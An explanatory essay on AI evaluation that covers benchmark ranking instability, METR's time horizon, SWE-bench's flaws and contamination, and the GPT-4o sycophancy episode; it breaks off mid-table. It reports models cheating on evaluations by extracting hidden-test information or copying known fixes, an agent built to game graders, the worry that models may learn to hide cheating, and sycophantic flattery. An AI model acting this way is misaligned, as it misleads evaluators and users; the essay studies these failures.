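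Zhang and Hardt used 18 benchmarks to measure how large the problem is in practice, which can't be inferred from Arrow's theorem. Their measure of diversity is 0 when every test puts the models in the same order and 1 when the orders look random. They then looked for changes that would disturb the final ranking most without altering the order on any single test.

Researchers ranked the top fifth of models on each of the 11 benchmarks that used win rates, then added weaker models. On more than half of these benchmarks, some choice of weaker models could move one of the top models by at least half the length of the ranking.

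For the seven that used average scores, they replaced some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that test but keeps their order. In the example above, A leads B by ten points on the first two tests and trails by three on the third. If the first two leads shrink to one point each, B has the higher average.

Zhang and Hardt found that more diverse benchmarks had less stable rankings. The correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96 on one measure and 0.77 on another for benchmarks that used averages. It was 0.61 and 0.50 for benchmarks that used win rates, for which they had to estimate many missing scores.

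These are worst cases found by a computer search, and ordinary additions would usually have smaller effects. Replacing nearly all of a test's answers also amounts to removing the test. But on the Open LLM leaderboard, which combined six quite different tests, one model could still move by 45% of the ranking's length even when at least half of each test's answers stayed intact. When tests are diverse, the ranking depends heavily on how much each one counts, which is a judgement about what matters.

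In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which a stable ranking is possible. They used HELM's results to rank models on the 57 subjects of MMLU by accuracy, response time and answer length. On world history, adding the less accurate Llama-2 to the comparison dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to below GPT-3.5. They found similar reversals in 44 of the subjects.

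Their alternative is to compare two models at a time and prefer the one that wins on more metrics. A third model can't affect that comparison, but the results can go round in a circle, as they did on formal logic:

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Across many choices of models and metrics, Gordienko and colleagues found no such cycle in about 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. Cycles never occurred with three measures of accuracy, but with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the method gave a consistent order only 81% of the time. The method is most dependable when the metrics give nearly the same results, which is also when reporting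 several of them tells the reader the least.

When no consistent order exists, they suggest checking whether one model beats every other. If none does, they suggest giving readers a shortlist with the conflicting comparisons. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, an online collection of machine-learning problems, 40 produced a full ranking, another 21 produced a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 produced a shortlist. A shortlist is less convenient than a ranking, but it leaves the final trade-off to the person who will use the model.

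### Composite indices and their versions

The weights in a composite index fix in advance how much a gain on one benchmark offsets a loss on another. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark results. The company changes the set of benchmarks as models improve and numbers each version of the index.

A new version of an index can change every model's score even when the models stay the same. Suppose an index averages two tests, on which model P scores 96 and 60 and model Q scores 94 and 58. P leads by 78 to 76. The index's makers then replace the first test, which both models have nearly mastered, with a harder one on which P scores 20 and Q scores 30. P's index falls to 40 and Q's to 44. The harder test may well be better at separating strong models, but comparing scores across the two versions would wrongly suggest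 that both models had become much worse.

The research institute Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index differently. Its method estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, using

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

where k is a number that reflects how sharply the benchmark separates models. If k is 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 140 and 27% on one of difficulty 160. The formula has the same shape as the one behind Chatbot Arena's ratings, with benchmarks taking the place of opponents.

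This method can compare models that have taken different tests, as long as other results connect those tests. Adding a harder benchmark doesn't necessarily lower every model's score, because the calculation estimates the benchmark's difficulty. But new results can shift the estimates for old models, because the calculation fits all the numbers together. The units are arbitrary, so a score of 150 does not mean 50% more ability than a score of 100.

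Both indices are based on the assumption that one number can usefully describe general ability. The safetywashing study gives this some support, since a single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in chat models' results. An index is a reasonable way to follow the whole field over several years, but two models with the same index score can have opposite strengths, so it is a poor way to choose a model for one job.

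### Where the effort goes

An index also affects what developers work on. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employee who divides effort between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In a simple version with two tasks,

pay = fixed wage + b₁ × effort on task 1 + b₂ × effort on task 2

Suppose an hour of work is equally tiring on either task. If b₁ is larger than b₂, the employee does best by spending every hour on task 1. An employer who wants both tasks done must therefore reward them equally. If no one can measure task 2, b₂ is zero, so b₁ should be zero too. A fixed wage then works better than a bonus, provided the employee is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, has less reason to encourage curiosity.

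The result depends on the tasks competing for effort. If work on one task makes the other easier, a bonus for the first can help both. This may be true of some AI capabilities, since better reasoning probably improves both mathematics and programming. It is less likely to be true of qualities such as admitting ignorance, which a developer can neglect without losing points on most capability tests.

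The fixed wage isn't an option for AI companies, because customers and investors reward them for high scores. Adding metrics is more practical, but it helps only with what the new metrics cover. An average also counts a point on any test equally, so developers have a reason to work on whichever test is easiest to gain points on.

Manheim makes a similar case for diverse metrics in *Building less-flawed metrics*. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and physical education don't affect it. Even a rough measure of the neglected subjects reduces the pressure to drop them. But more tests don't help if pupils can cheat on all of them in the same way.

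One method can game several public benchmarks at once. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes deliberately training small "cheating" models on the test sets of all ten HELM Lite scenarios. Because the answers were available, the researchers could use the same method for translation, medicine and mathematics.

Manheim also suggests keeping metrics secret, choosing them after the work is done, or giving them random weights. All three make it harder to aim at the score. A leaderboard could announce 20 possible tests and draw five by lot after developers have submitted their models. A developer who had prepared for only a few of the tests would gain less from that preparation. But developers may think the draw unfair, especially if a different one would have put them first.

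A secret metric becomes less effective as participants work out what it measures, so Manheim recommends using it once and then replacing it. None of these methods helps if the goal is unclear, and randomly weighting five poor measures of usefulness still produces a poor measure.

### METR's time horizon

The nonprofit research group METR measures AI models in a more familiar unit, time. It gives them software tasks and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

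METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. In a simplified form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + t / h)

where t is the time the task would take a person and h is the horizon. A model with a horizon of 12 hours would succeed on half of the 12-hour tasks, 80% of the three-hour tasks and 92% of the one-hour tasks. METR's actual calculation also estimates how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

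METR's time horizon is easy to misread. A horizon of 12 hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, not that it can work for 12 hours without a break. It may finish such a task much faster than a person. A success rate of one half would also be far too low for most jobs. The tasks are all about software, so the result may not apply to other work.

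METR's time horizon estimates are uncertain even when nothing unusual happens. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mostly on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as raising the score by exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. In another, it found hidden source code that revealed the answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

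| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | Not given |

One set of results can give three different success rates, depending on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two without cheating, fails four and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if evaluators discard those attempts and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last rate is above 50%, so only counting cheating as success would put the model's time horizon beyond the length of these tasks.

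Each rule also has a fault. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts can bias the estimate if a model cheats most on the tasks it finds hardest, and in Sol's case it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, although the longest tasks take a person about a day.

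METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI, and concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. This is controlled proxy use, because METR set its own best-known metric aside when the metric failed.

However, the replacement evidence was less independent. OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, and a trend is least reliable for spotting a model that departs from it. OpenAI's staff also had to approve METR's post. METR reports that this review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information.

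METR warned that it might become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. The standard rule would then count undetected cheating as success, raising the reported time horizon with no visible warning.

### What readers learned about Sol

Press reports repeated the main caveat well. R&D World gave all three values, the wide interval around 71 hours and METR's statement that none was robust. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stated the problem in its headline and explained that a time horizon is not how long the model runs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gave a range of 11.3 to over 270 hours and added that METR trusted none of the figures.

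Some press coverage lost the finer qualifications. METR's comparison of cheating rates covered only public models that it had tested with one kind of agent software, but The Decoder wrote of the highest rate ever recorded among all publicly tested models. Transformer used the 11.3-hour figure to place Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. That figure is the natural one to compare because it comes from METR's standard rule, but its interval of 5 to 40 hours is too wide to support a confident ranking.

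The choice matters even more in a forecast, which usually needs one value per model. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, so a forecaster who assumes that horizons double every four months would predict a given milestone about 18 months earlier by starting from the higher figure. A chart that plots only 11.3 hours hides this choice, and leaving Sol out would be more honest than plotting it without its interval.

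### Separate minimum requirements

Anyone who has to approve or reject a system can avoid ranking by setting a minimum score for each quality. Unlike an average, separate minimums don't let a strength make up for a weakness. Suppose one system scores 95 on four safety measures and 40 on a fifth, while another scores 80 on all five. The first has the higher average, 84 against 80, but only the second passes if each measure has a minimum of 70.

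*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes that AI systems for high-risk uses be scored from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and be required to reach a minimum on each. Saparning compares this to aviation, where missing documents can ground a mechanically sound aircraft. Low-risk administrative uses could still be assessed by weighted averages.

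The proposal is untested and its details need work. For example, Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, but the formula requires a high risk score, so it would favour dangerous systems unless the scale were reversed. The general idea doesn't depend on that formula, and it suits qualities that can't make up for one another, such as excellent record-keeping and a working off switch.

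Minimums also remove the reward for raising a score ever higher, a change Manheim recommends to reduce gaming. But people then aim for the limit. Manheim says a cap on flight crews' working hours, for example, may have led airlines to schedule crews right up to it. A company just below a minimum also has a strong reason to cheat, and one just above it has little reason to improve.

Using several tests also raises the chance that a good system fails one by bad luck. If it has a 5% chance of failing each of five tests, and the errors are independent, it has a 23% chance of failing at least one. Regulators could reduce this risk by allowing retests, but unlimited retests would let weak systems pass by luck.

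Saparning's rule for safety-critical uses requires the lower end of each score's confidence interval to exceed the minimum. For a dangerous capability, the equivalent is to require the upper end to stay below a maximum. Suppose a regulator required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 20 hours. Sol's standard estimate of 11.3 hours would fall below the limit, but the upper end of its interval, 40 hours, would not. If the regulator used the upper end, OpenAI would have to add the safeguards, and it would have a reason to help make the measurement more precise.

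## SWE-bench: automated tests checked by software maintainers

Programming seems well suited to automated scoring because a computer can check in minutes whether a program runs. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, relies on such checks. Its tasks come from real fixes to 12 open-source Python projects, and a model's score is the percentage of tasks it completes. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a filtered selection of the tasks, became standard in announcements of new models. The score stands in for how useful a model is to the people who maintain software, some of whom have now reviewed the models' code.

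### One task from start to finish

Open-source projects keep their code in a public repository, often on GitHub, where users report faults as "issues". A programmer who has fixed an issue submits the fix as a pull request. The project's maintainers, who are responsible for the code, review the request, ask for changes, and either merge it into the main version or reject it.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a simple task from Django, a toolkit for building websites. One Django function checks a visitor's username and password against a database, and the task is to keep it from querying the database when there is no username. A model receives the text of the issue describing this problem and a copy of the repository from before the repair. It has to find the relevant code and write a patch, which is a list of lines to add and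 remove. The human programmer's patch added two lines that make the function stop immediately if the username or password is missing.

A grading program then applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. For the Django task, such a test could call the function without a username and count the database queries. Tests in the second set pass before and after a correct repair, so they catch patches that break something else. The model completes the task only if every test passes.

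A patch can pass all the tests and run correctly but still be unwelcome because it makes the code harder for the next person to change. It might repeat the same check in five places, ignore the project's naming rules, or leave the documentation describing the old behaviour.

### METR's first comparison

METR's *Research Update* (2025) measured how much the tests leave out. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two large, mature projects. The issues had taken the human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The model passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its pull requests and judged that a maintainer could not merge any of them without substantial extra work.

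| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or wrong documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Except in the first row, the patches that passed were about as faulty as those that failed. Only four patches passed, so each percentage for that group could easily have been different. The two projects also have unusually strict standards, and METR's staff were guessing what the maintainers would accept.

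### The maintainers' verdicts

METR (2026) replaced the guess with judgements from four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models for 95 issues and said whether they would merge each patch or request changes. METR did not tell them which patches came from a model. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had instructed the models to write any.

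The maintainers would have merged a third to a half of the patches that passed the automated tests. To adjust for the maintainers' strictness, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers accepted 68% of those. After the adjustment, roughly half of the models' test-passing patches were still unacceptable, and the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' verdict than by the tests (35 points without the adjustment).

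Many of the objections concerned code quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the patch broke other code or did not resolve the issue, failures that the tests should have caught. GPT-5 did substantially worse than Anthropic's models on code quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more successes than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem.

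The low acceptance of human patches shows how much reviewers disagree. METR dealt with this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The division makes an assumption that a short formula brings out. If q is the share of patches that really are good enough, then

share accepted = q × a + (1 − q) × b

where a is the chance that a maintainer accepts a good patch and b the chance that a maintainer accepts a bad one. METR's method sets a to 68% and b to zero. If maintainers also let through 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that only 41% of the patches were good enough, so the adjustment may flatter the models. The 68% is also uncertain, since with 47 patches the margin of error is about 13 points either way. But even 55% would be higher than the share of test-passing model patches that the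 maintainers accepted, so the gap is probably real even though its size is not well known.

METR checked some other explanations. Maintainers saw the same issue several times, but their verdicts did not become noticeably harsher or more lenient as they went on. The result was similar under a looser criterion, which counted a patch if it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The maintainers' scores also seemed to rise more slowly from one model to the next than the test scores did, but that difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best when they were released.

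The gap greatly affects forecasts. METR applied its time-horizon method to the same data and estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests, and on tasks of about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length.

### What it would cost to fix the patches

A rejected patch may still be useful. Human contributors normally get comments from a maintainer and try again, but the models had only one attempt. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not produce acceptable work, and thinks better instructions might remove many of the faults.

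In the earlier study, METR's staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to bring a test-passing patch up to standard, and 42 minutes when all 15 patches were included. Maintainers had taken an average of 78 minutes to do the tasks from scratch. On these figures, the model saves about 36 minutes per task, minus the time it takes to instruct the model and read its patch. The net saving may be small or negative. In a randomised trial from early 2025, METR had found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools.

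These results cover models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write tidier code. Repeating the study is expensive. The tests can grade a new model overnight, but METR had to find maintainers by cold email and pay them by the hour, and its study still covered only 19% of the benchmark's issues.

### Merged code that does not work

A maintainer's approval is also a proxy for good software, and it can fail in the same way as a test score. METR's maintainers knew that their answers would not affect their projects. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that maintainers of real projects merged 57% of AI agents' pull requests meant to make code faster, and 65% of people's. The median time to merge was about two minutes for the agents' requests, which is too short for much reading, and more than two and a half hours for people's.

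*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) ran 30 merged performance fixes by agents and found that 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 made no significant difference or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fixes also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not show whether the fix worked. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged requests by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human work in the same projects. If 10% of human merges need a fix, that corresponds to about 15% of the agents'. The difference is modest, and the same agent supplied most of the fixes.

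METR adds that maintainers' standards may change as agents write and review more of the code. If projects come to accept what agents usually produce, a rising acceptance rate will not show that the agents have improved.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

Experts had already reviewed the benchmark before METR's study. The original SWE-bench contained tasks that nobody could fairly be expected to solve, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three engineers checking each one. OpenAI kept 500 and released them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that 5% to 10% of those were still faulty.

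By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the remaining tasks were the cause, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of these tasks.

Most of the flawed tests were too narrow: they rejected correct patches over details the issue never mentioned. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests required a function called get_annotation, so a patch that solved the problem without a function of that name would fail. Other tests were too wide, checking behavior that the issue didn't describe. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original human-written fix had resolved three issues, but the model received the description of only one.

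The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks that OpenAI picked out. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, which is well above Epoch AI's estimate and does not include any faults in the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not pick out. If those 82 tasks were impossible, the highest possible score without cheating would be about 84%, and the leading models would already have been close to it.

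Some models, however, were solving tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. The tests for one, again from Django, required a parameter called edit_only that the task did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three could reproduce at least some original fixes or exact details of the task descriptions. Given a fragment of the issue about missing usernames, GPT-5.2 produced the two-line fix.

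The two faults reinforce each other. When a test requires a name that the task description doesn't give, a model trained on the project's later history passes, while a capable model without that knowledge fails. The hardest tasks were meant to distinguish between the best models, but the results partly reflected what each model had seen in training. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same.

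OpenAI was not a neutral judge, because models from its competitor Anthropic had led the benchmark for most of its history. Outsiders can easily check OpenAI's worked examples, but they cannot check its total because it did not publish its verdict on each task.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*) built it from 1,865 longer tasks in 41 repositories and kept the tasks from 30 of those repositories private. For the open-source part, they chose projects with copyleft licences, hoping companies would exclude them from their training data. These licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, people rewrote the task descriptions to add missing requirements and checked that the tests were relevant. OpenAI's contamination check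 found some leaks, but no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then repeated its audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which led to 200 tasks being judged broken. In the other, five engineers per task judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that one task description asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two.

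A score of 80.3% means the top model passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers found no fault in only 482. The model must therefore have passed at least 105 tasks that they considered broken. Overly lenient tests could explain at most about 69 of these passes, because the engineers named leniency as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. At least 36 passes remain on tasks with tests that were too strict, or descriptions that were incomplete or misleading. The model may have guessed the missing requirement from the surrounding code, as a good programmer might, or it may have already known the answer.

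Expert review worked well in exposing faults that the score did not show, and OpenAI twice changed what it reported and recommended. But the first change only moved attention to another benchmark with the same design. That benchmark also uses tests written for one particular human repair to judge whether a different repair is correct. The second time, OpenAI named no successor and asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write for the purpose.

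### Validity as something that wears out

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat this cycle as normal. In their model a benchmark's validity is a stock that runs down and needs replenishing. They write a system's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise / B

where B is the benchmark's validity. B is a sum over all the tasks, and each task contributes

weight × closeness to the frontier × (1 − exposure)

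A task contributes most when its difficulty matches the ability of the best current models. If all or none of these models solve it, the task doesn't distinguish between them. Exposure ranges from 0, for a task nobody could have prepared for, to 1, for a task that has leaked completely.

A benchmark with six useful, secret tasks of equal weight has a B of 6. If two years later every leading model solves four of the tasks and the other two have half leaked, B falls to 2 × 0.5 = 1. Random noise then affects the score six times as much as before, even though nobody has changed the benchmark or miscalculated the score.

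Esposito and Zhang argue that the remaining information becomes concentrated in the hardest tasks, which few people can write, so replacements become increasingly expensive. They cite pay data from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI work. The hardest tasks there earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than the easiest. This is evidence that difficult evaluation work is scarce, but it does not test the claim that benchmarks wear out as their model describes.

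SWE-bench Verified only partly fits the general account. Its hardest tasks were the least trustworthy, because broken tests are one reason a task stays unsolved. Of the 138 that OpenAI audited, fewer than 60 were free of serious flaws. As models improve, the tasks that still separate them may therefore be a mix of hard problems and faulty ones, and experts have to work out which are which. ImageNet's ranking survived heavy use, but the fixes behind SWE-bench were in public repositories from which language-model developers collect training data, so models may have already seen them.

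### High scores without solutions

Besides memorising a fix, an agent can pass without doing the work by exploiting weaknesses in the software that runs and grades the tests. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to do this. It achieved perfect or nearly perfect scores on most of the eight benchmarks they audited, without solving any tasks. The result shows that the scores were open to abuse, but it does not show that any ranked model had done so.

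Evidence about ordinary models comes from transcripts, the records of what an agent wrote and did during a task. A score gives only the outcome, but a transcript may show that the agent took a shortcut. In its 2025 study, METR found several runs in which the agent had looked up the human programmer's solution on GitHub. It checked the other runs on the same issues, found a few more, and excluded them all. Without the transcripts, these runs would have counted as successes. Transcripts also revealed GPT-5.2's recollection of Django's version history.

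Some models also copied the correct solution from a project's change history on SWE-bench Pro, and Artificial Analysis removed the benchmark from its index of coding agents in June 2026. According to The Decoder, the substitute test raised the score of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, above Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

Entries such as "Codex with GPT-5.5" combine a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, passes it information and runs its commands. The harness can change the score. METR noted that the SWE-bench runs it used, which came from Epoch AI, tended to score lower than the figures published by the models' developers, perhaps because Epoch AI had done less to tune its harness for the benchmark. Internet access also matters, because it lets an agent consult a manual but also find the finished repair. In the original SWE-bench, the operating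 system or Python version made some tests fail for reasons unrelated to the repair. Scores are hard to compare unless these details are reported.

Reading a transcript may not reveal that the tested model had memorized the answer. A benchmark run also produces hundreds of transcripts, so evaluators increasingly use other models for the first reading.

### An audit trail for leaderboards

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail." Under this rule, whoever publishes a score should also publish how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what anyone did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they should report a separate score for that part. Ganhotra wants the same from companies that advertise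 results on private tests, such as OpenAI, which reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on its "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without describing the tasks.

The separate score is probably the most useful item, because buyers who never read an audit can use it to see differences that the usual score hides. Two models might each complete 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and score 80%. If the first completes none of the 82 flawed tasks, it has solved 400 of the 418 others, or 96%. If the second completes 31 of the flawed tasks, it has solved 369 of the 418, or 88%.

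Written caveats have a weaker record. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement included a note about evidence of memorisation with its SWE-bench Pro score, and Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies kept advertising the scores. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around it. That would be a clear case of value capture, but it is hypothetical. Ganhotra also cites a survey in which 100 heads of corporate IT said that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model, but they may be using those scores carefully.

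A complete audit trail could also speed up the loss of validity that Esposito and Zhang describe, because publishing the hidden requirements of each task shows developers what to train for. Esposito and Zhang therefore distinguish openness about the tasks, which they expect to reduce validity, from openness about the procedure, which they expect to increase it. These are assumptions of their model, not findings, but the distinction is useful. Publishing a list of faulty tasks does little further harm to a benchmark that is already public. For a private benchmark, an independent auditor could examine the tasks and publish only the methods and the totals.

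### Scoring whether a maintainer would merge

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' judgement into the benchmark itself. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 private tasks created by more than 20 open-source maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. The whole set therefore took more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

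The maintainers wrote criteria for each task and divided them into blockers, which would stop a merge, and lesser points such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. When FrontierCode came out in June 2026, the top-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

Several of its methods address faults described above. The grading program runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail. This check would have caught the empty tests in *Merged, Not Measured*. If a correct patch uses a different function name from the reference solution, a language model adjusts the tests to match, so the pylint problem should not recur. Each task's author also tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad patch. Snorkel AI's 2026 benchmark, *Senior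 SWE-Bench*, similarly combines tests that adapt to the submitted solution with measures of code quality.

Some blockers are matters of taste. One task asks for a new function to print warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but the patch failed because a later change to the function would have affected only the first line. Many programmers would agree with that objection, but perhaps not with a score of zero. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches, so one maintainer's list of blockers isn't enough to establish what maintainers in general would accept.

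Cognition also sells a product that competes on this kind of test, and the claim that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than its rivals comes from Cognition's own analysis. Lu and colleagues apply that figure to wrongly accepted patches in one place and to all grading errors in another. The benchmark has also changed quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives a run zero if the agent consulted a source containing the solution, and Cognition's own leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

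Maintainers wrote FrontierCode's grading criteria, but they do not read the patches it grades, and a language model applies some of the criteria. Developers who want a high score will learn what such criteria reward, even without seeing the tasks. Cognition could check whether the score still tracks acceptable code by periodically repeating METR's exercise with maintainers who did not write the criteria. Before seeing the scores, these maintainers would decide which of the newest patches they would merge.

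## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' doubts against good metrics

OpenAI has expert testers talk to each new version of ChatGPT before release and judge how it behaves. In April 2025 some of them had doubts about an update whose test results were good. OpenAI released the update anyway and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction or qualification. Agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count. The April update flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

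The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million and attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second account, on 2 May, described the training and the launch decision in more detail.

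### User approval as a training signal

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

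A simplified version of the reward is

reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × user approval

where w is the weight on approval. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer gets a primary score of 0.8 and an approval score of 0.5, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval (w) | Reward for honest answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
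| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Two changes that each raised w by 0.1 would look harmless if developers tested them separately, but together they would make flattery the better answer. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the update, which combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

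Outside research partly supports this diagnosis. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, graded how agreeable the answers were in three datasets of human preferences. In Chatbot Arena's public votes, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. That gap of 8.6 points rose to 23.4 when the user had made an invalid moral claim. For such claims in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, people slightly favoured the less agreeable answer, by 2.3 points. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably resemble the Arena votes more closely, because both come from people rating answers to their own questions.

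Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three small open models through each stage of training. Training on preferences made them more sycophantic in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after training on ordinary text and example answers. Human approval may therefore not be the main source of sycophancy. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, which concerns the addition of one training signal to a model whose sycophancy another signal had restrained.

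### The evidence before launch

OpenAI had four kinds of evidence about the update:

| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
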